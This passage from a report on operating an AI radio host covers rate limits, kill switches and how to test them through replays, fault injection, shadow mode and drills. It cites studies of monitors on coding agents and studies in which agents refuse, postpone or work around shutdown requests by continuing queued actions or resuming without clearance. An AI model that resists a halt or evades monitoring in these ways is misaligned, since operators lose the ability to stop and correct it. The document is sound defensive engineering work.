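| People who get the same message | Songs and chat | Ordinary news | Accusations, callers' requests, news that could set off a crowd | Urgent warnings with a safe precaution, such as closing windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2,500 | Host airs it, person reads a weekly sample | Host airs it above the confidence threshold | One person approves | Host airs it at once and pages a producer |
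| 2,500 to 100,000 | Host airs it, person reads a daily sample | One person approves | One person approves | Host airs it at once and pages a producer |
| Over 100,000 | Host airs it, person reads an hourly sample | One person approves | Two people approve | Host airs it at once and pages a producer |

The last column is the same for every audience because waiting harms each listener just as much at a large station as at a small one.

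An operator might try to stay in the top row by splitting the station into ten channels with 2,000 listeners each. If all ten air the same story, it reaches 20,000 people and one check protects them all, so the story belongs in the middle row. The top row is right if each channel writes its own local news, because a check on one story then protects only 2,000 people. A change to the channels' shared prompt affects all 20,000 people in either case.

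None of these limits would stop a slow drift in what the host says. This station normally produces 10 million exposures a day. If its host fell into a template like Gemini's for 84 days, it would produce 840 million exposures, about 4,000 times as many as in the half-hour fault, without exceeding the rate limit. Most would do little harm, unless the host were drifting towards threats or medical advice.

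A shutdown timer like the one in the Model Spec can deal with this. The host's permission to speak could expire each week unless an editor read 30 randomly chosen scripts and compared them with 30 from the host's first week. If one script in ten had gone wrong, the editor would have a 96% chance of seeing at least one of them. If the permission expired, the station would play music.

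## Testing the limits and breakers

The example assumed that the station could halt a fault in five minutes. An operator has to find out how quickly a real breaker trips, how many faults it misses, and whether the producer on call at four in the morning can work the switch.

### What a test should measure

| Measure | What the tester records |
|---|---|
| Missed faults | Share of test faults that never trip the breaker |
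| False trips | Halts per 1,000 normal messages |
| Time to stop | Minutes from the first faulty message until the last one airs |
| Exposure before stop | Messages aired in that time, multiplied by the listeners to each |
| Resumption | Whether output restarts only after approval, without the fault or the old queue |

A breaker's median stopping time can be short even when one slow stop allows most of the harm. Suppose a breaker halts nine test faults within a minute each and the tenth after ten hours. The median is under a minute. At the example station, which airs 21 messages an hour to 20,000 listeners, the slow stop allows 4.2 million exposures, compared with about 180,000 for the nine quick stops combined.

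A breaker can also get credit for catching a fault when it tripped at the wrong time. In *StepShield*, Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on simulated runs of coding agents, labeling the step where each agent first went wrong. One monitor, with 847 pattern rules, flagged 86% of the bad runs, but more than three-quarters of its alerts came before the agent had done anything wrong. The alert came within three steps after the fault began in only 23% of the runs it flagged, compared with 24% for alerts at random moments.

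Felicia and colleagues conclude that pattern rules are unsuited to real-time monitoring. That is too broad for radio, where a program can measure the fault directly by counting repeated sentences, without inferring an agent's intentions. Their scoring rule is still good. Under it, if a breaker halts a normal news bulletin on Monday and the host gets stuck on Tuesday, Monday's halt counts as a false trip.

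### Replaying past failures

The cheapest test is to run the breaker on old scripts:

1. The operator collects every script from before, during and after a past failure, with the time each one aired.
2. Someone who doesn't know the breaker's settings marks where the fault began.
3. A program feeds the scripts to the breaker in their original order and at their original times.
4. The tester records when the breaker trips, and how often it trips on normal scripts.

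Andon Labs' counts for Gemini's phrase "Stay in the manifest" allow a rough version of this test. Gemini first used the phrase on 6 January 2026, and was using it 80 times a day by 10 January and 229 times a day by 14 January. The Decoder gives the same two daily counts. One breaker might trip at the 20th use of a phrase in a day and another at the 100th. The table fills in the missing days in two ways, assuming a single use on the first day.

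| Trigger level | Trips by, at the latest | If uses rose by equal numbers each day | If uses rose by equal percentages each day | Uses aired before the halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 10 January | 7 January | 9 January | 21 to 33 |
| 100 a day | 14 January | 11 January | 11 January | About 220 to 300 |

With 20,000 listeners, the lower level would have allowed roughly 420,000 to 660,000 exposures, and the higher one 4.4 to 6 million.

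The real dates could fall outside both estimates. Gemini may have said the phrase once a day until 9 January and 80 times the next day, or passed 100 on 8 January and then dropped back. The right time to stop also depends on when the fault began. Since a single "Stay in the manifest" is an ordinary sign-off, the person marking the scripts might put the start at 10 January. On either estimate, the lower level would then trip too early and get no credit under Felicia and colleagues' rule.

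The published counts also can't show how often either breaker would have tripped by mistake. The lower level, 20 uses a day, is less than one an hour, so it would certainly need an exception for the station's name. Andon published the count for this phrase because it came to dominate the broadcasts. Other phrases may have passed 20 uses a day and then faded, and only the full scripts would show how many. A trigger level chosen after seeing these figures will seem to work better than it does, so it should be tested on a different failure.

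An operator with no failures of its own can test with failures recorded elsewhere. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, lists 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which AI agents overran their budgets, which would make good material for testing a rate limit. The list can't show how common such failures are, because Khan went looking for them. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) reports 74 potential endless loops in the code of 47 of the 6,549 agent projects scanned.

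Simply replaying the log can't test resumption, because the old scripts continue as if nothing had stopped them. *ShutdownMod* (2026) addresses a similar problem by inserting a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded agent run and giving the conversation to a live model. The model can then stop, postpone, refuse or ask to check the request's signature. A station could cut its log where the breaker tripped, trim the history, and let the live model continue. If the catchphrase comes back within a day of scripts, the station has not trimmed enough.

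### Injecting faults

Replay covers only failures that have already happened. In *fault injection*, testers cause a fault on purpose and record how the safeguards respond. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026), a study of AI agents that message each other, points out that many faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too dangerous to wait for. Software engineers also inject faults into systems in use, a practice called *chaos engineering* that *ReliabilityBench* (2026) traces to Netflix. A broadcaster should first inject faults into a copy of its system that is disconnected from the transmitter.

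To find out when the detector fails to flag a stuck phrase, the tester adds the same sentence to every script, then to every fifth script, and then rewords it each time.

To simulate a burst of posts, the tester submits scripts far faster than the host ever writes them. If the token bucket holds five tokens and gains 30 an hour, the gate should let through at most 35 scripts in the first hour, whether 60 arrive or 6,000. A chlorine warning submitted during the burst should still air.

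To simulate a dead detector, the tester switches the detector off. The gate should treat the missing score as a fault and start the fallback. A badly written gate will treat the missing score as "no repeats found" and air everything.

Failures like the last one are easy to overlook because nothing appears to be wrong. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the checks that decide whether an AI agent has finished its work. In code that had already passed review, it found 47 checks that would pass if the thing being checked was absent. One was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for a known set of publications, so it never examined invented cases cited to any other publication. A repetition detector that receives an empty transcript would likewise find nothing wrong.

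This benefit of fault injection has been measured, but in defects found rather than incidents prevented. Evidence that systems tested this way fail less often is harder to find. The choice of faults also limits what a good result shows. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) draws its faults from public bug reports, which over-represent the problems people notice, so it calls its method a stress test rather than a certificate.

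### Running the breaker in shadow mode

In *shadow mode*, the breaker reads live output and records when it would have tripped, but can't stop anything. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company that tests new limits on its staff's use of AI models this way before the limits can block requests.

Shadow mode is the best test for false trips because normal messages are plentiful and more varied than those a tester would invent. *BACGUARD* (2026), a study of a website security filter, found that a real browser made kinds of requests missing from the synthetic test data. Scores on cases written to fool a filter are an even poorer guide to everyday errors, as *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (2026) notes about its own results.

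A person still has to judge each halt the breaker would have made, along with a random sample of the messages that passed. Comparing a new breaker with the old one can't replace this review. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) warns that when a shadow rule and the active rule disagree, either may be wrong, so the disagreement is only a case to investigate.

Few people have published tests of breakers on deployed language-model agents, and there seem to be none for an AI broadcaster. The closest test is in *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026), which covers a detector that raises alarms and leaves the decision to a person. Wu runs an agent system that writes digests and analyses for its user. The detector looks for errors that the system has turned into plausible content, such as an error page that became a report on a "platform crisis".

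On its first live run, in shadow mode, the detector flagged a star rating that about ten sources had legitimately repeated. Wu corrected the rule the same day, and the detector raised no alarms over the next 26 days. Wu had written down the conditions for switching it on before looking at the shadow data, so that enthusiasm for the project would not influence the decision. The detector then ran for 12 recorded days, able to lower quality scores and page a person, and again raised no alarms. Wu therefore reports its live precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as undefined instead of perfect.

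The switch from shadow to live mode was faulty. Before using it, Wu discovered that the detector never loaded the setting, so it would have stayed in shadow mode while everyone believed it was live. After that repair, an audit on the first live day found that the program added alarms too late to affect the scores. A station should therefore inject a harmless fault right after switching a breaker on and confirm that the output stops.

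Wu's detector also could not have detected 16 of 24 past incidents, because they left no trace in the content it checked. In some cases, for example, a program had failed silently. An earlier study of the same system found that people reading the output as ordinary users had discovered about 70% of its silent failures, while thousands of automated tests kept passing. This evidence comes from one system, and Wu built the detector and judged the results, with help from Claude. Even so, it is a good reason for an editor to keep reading scripts after the station has installed a breaker.

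### Unannounced drills

A kill switch depends on a person, so the operator has to test the person too. An unannounced drill could work like this:

1. A manager picks a random time, nights included, and tells nobody on the shift.
2. The manager sends the producer the alert that a real fault would send, with a recording of a faulty broadcast that never goes on air.
3. The producer uses the real switch to stop the host. Music takes over, and official alerts keep their own route.
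4. A receiver outside the station records the last item from the host that listeners hear.
5. The producer restarts the host by the normal procedure, and the manager writes down each delay.

The drill uses a simulated fault to trigger a real stop, which is safe because the worst result is that listeners hear some extra music. A drill should never ask anyone to prepare a public warning on the live system, since Hawaii's false missile alert began as a drill.

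The manager should check every channel the agent uses. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a framework for testing agents, lists ways that a stop can fail: the agent carries out queued actions, publishes after the signal, resumes without clearance, or agrees to pause but keeps using its tools. *The Law of Stop* (2026) explains that instructions a model has already issued may still be carried out after the model is halted, and that someone can restart a program on another server after the first server shuts down. Different companies may control the model and the program. A station that rents its model can't turn off the supplier's computers, but it can close its own gate, revoke the agent's passwords and clear the queue.

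A drill can also count how much the agent does after it is told to stop. One experiment in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) sends a halt after an agent's first or second command and counts the commands that follow. It also runs the same task without a halt to confirm that the agent would otherwise have continued.

Some kill switches try to persuade the model to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) tests this approach with signals planted in an agent's environment. The best method halted 98% of malicious runs in one set-up with Grok 4.3 and 83% in another with GPT-5.2. Such signals could help a website defend itself against a stranger's agent. But a broadcaster can cut off its own output without the model's cooperation, so it should not accept a switch that fails about one time in six.

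### How many trials are enough

If a breaker misses a share p of faults, the chance that it catches all n independent test faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the highest miss rate still plausible at 95% confidence, about 3/n. To show that the miss rate is under 1%, a tester therefore needs about 300 trials without a miss. If the breaker misses once, the tester needs more than 470 trials in total.

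| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed with no miss | Trials needed with one miss | Time for the no-miss trials at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 7 months |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 14 months |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | Nearly 6 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 58 years |

Drills are therefore too slow to show that the miss rate is low, whereas a program can inject 300 faults into a copy of the station overnight. Drills are for finding problems like expired passwords and unanswered telephones.

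Passing a small test is weak evidence that a detector works. Wu's detector caught all six past faults in its test set, but a detector that misses 39% of such faults would still catch all six one time in twenty. Wu's detector caught none of four new kinds of fault, because Wu had built its rules from past faults.

The calculation also covers only faults like those tested. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, the checks wrongly passed none of 209 injected faults, which put the error rate below 1.8% by a slightly more cautious formula than 3/n. When they injected a new family of faults without changing the checks, the checks wrongly passed 23.3% of them. Similarly, 300 tests with one stuck phrase reveal almost nothing about how the breaker handles a template or a burst of posts.

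Testing for false trips takes even larger samples because normal messages are so numerous. At 500 messages a day, a false-trip rate of 0.1% per message halts the station every two days on average. If the host gets stuck once in 100 days, the producer receives about fifty false alarms for each real one, and may start to press "resume" without looking. Limiting false halts to one a month requires a rate of at most 1 in 15,000 messages. Showing that the rate is this low at 95% confidence takes about 45,000 normal messages without a false trip, or 90 days in shadow mode.

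*BACGUARD* reports that its filter blocked none of 1,732 legitimate requests from a traffic generator, which puts its false-block rate below 0.22%. That is respectable for a website filter, but a breaker with a 0.22% rate would halt this station about once a day.

One remedy is to trip the breaker only when two messages in a row look faulty. If the detector's mistakes were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per message would then cause a false halt about once in five and a half years. But mistakes tend to cluster, as they did with Wu's star ratings, so the real improvement would be smaller. The rule would also let one more faulty message air before each justified halt.

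The number of false halts depends on how many messages a system writes, not how many people receive them. At Grok's autumn 2025 pace of 8,500 English replies an hour, a breaker that tripped wrongly on 0.1% of replies would cause about 200 false halts a day. A system that busy needs a breaker that trips on patterns across many replies.

### Test duties in trading and emergency alerting

Testing takes about the same effort whatever the audience size, so it is worth more when the audience is larger. The rules for the US Emergency Alert System, through which broadcasters and cable companies relay official warnings, work roughly this way. *Tests of EAS procedures*, in the online federal regulations (eCFR), requires cable systems with at least 5,000 subscribers to test their alert codes every week on all programmed channels. Smaller systems need to test only one channel, and low-power FM stations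 need only log the weekly tests they receive.

The weekly tests must take place on random days and at random times. Monthly tests alternate between day and night, and stations must relay them within an hour. Both are useful models for an AI station's drills, although they test equipment more than people. A broadcaster may take part in at most two tests a year that use the codes for real emergencies, and the organiser must tell the public beforehand that there is no emergency.

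National tests find problems that routine ones miss. In October 2023, 96.6% of participants received the test message but only 93.6% relayed it, according to *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024). Most participants already had to test their equipment every week. About 23% of the alert units had outdated software or no longer supported regular updates. Fully updated units relayed the message 95% of the time, and unsupported ones 85%. In Guam, only a third of participants succeeded.

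The relay rate was 87.1% in 2021, but the later increase doesn't show that testing improved it. The FCC thought the likely reason was that the 2023 test started through a more resilient system. The next national test, the first in three years, was on 17 November 2026 (Coats, 2026, *FCC, FEMA Set First Nationwide EAS Test Since 2023*). By that afternoon, initial reports had mentioned no major technical problems (Langan, 2026, *Nationwide EAS Test Runs Without Major Hiccups*). Detailed results are due on 4 January 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *FCC System Records Nov. 17 EAS Test as Conducted*).

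The European Commission's RTS 6 requires trading firms in the EU to run a stress test every year, away from the live market. The test checks that their systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest number of messages they handled in the past six months. The firms must also test their emergency plans each year and periodically check that staff with enough authority can reach one another outside trading hours.

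Testing at twice the recent peak would not be enough for a public AI account, since Grok's image output once rose fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next. A trading firm's volume can jump too, but an AI account can become a craze overnight, so its operator should test limits at twenty or fifty times the peak. These tests are inexpensive on a copy of the system, which can use stored scripts instead of generating new ones with a model.

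### What a small audience can't reveal

Staged release limits the harm from a bad change, but some faults appear only when many people are present, partly because viewers respond to what they see. Suppose one viewer in 100 answers an offensive reply by asking the bot for another. If each reply has 20 views, it leads to an average of 0.2 more offensive replies, and the episode soon ends. If each has 200 views, it leads to two more, those lead to four, and the tenth round has over 1,000. In a trial with the smaller audience, the bot would occasionally say something offensive and then stop, so testers would not see this growth.

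A small trial may also include no attackers. If one listener in 1,000 is an attacker, as assumed earlier, a trial with 200 listeners has an 82% chance of including none. Attackers may try harder at a larger station, where success is worth more. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, an attacker could profit by betting against a stock before posting a fake headline. The headline barely moved the price by itself, so the profit depended on enough AI agents reacting to it.

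A small chatbot trial also produces few messages, so a rare fault may not appear until after the full release. A radio host with a larger audience doesn't speak more often, but gets more callers and therefore more unusual requests.

An operator can partly make up for a small trial by paying people to attack the host, with a bonus for anything they get on air, and by sending simulated complaints at the rate a full audience would produce. Simulation can also test a breaker at sizes the system has not yet reached. Wang and Saxena's fake headline rarely crashed the market with 100 agents but usually did with 200, so a test with 100 would have been misleading. They then tested an automatic freeze together with hard loss limits in 15 versions of the market with 400 agents, varying market depth, the agents' speed and the mix of models. In every version, these controls kept the deepest fall within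 1.1 percentage points of what it would have been without agents.

No simulation includes everything a real crowd will do, so an operator should repeat the tests as the audience grows, perhaps at every tenfold increase, and start with tighter limits each time.
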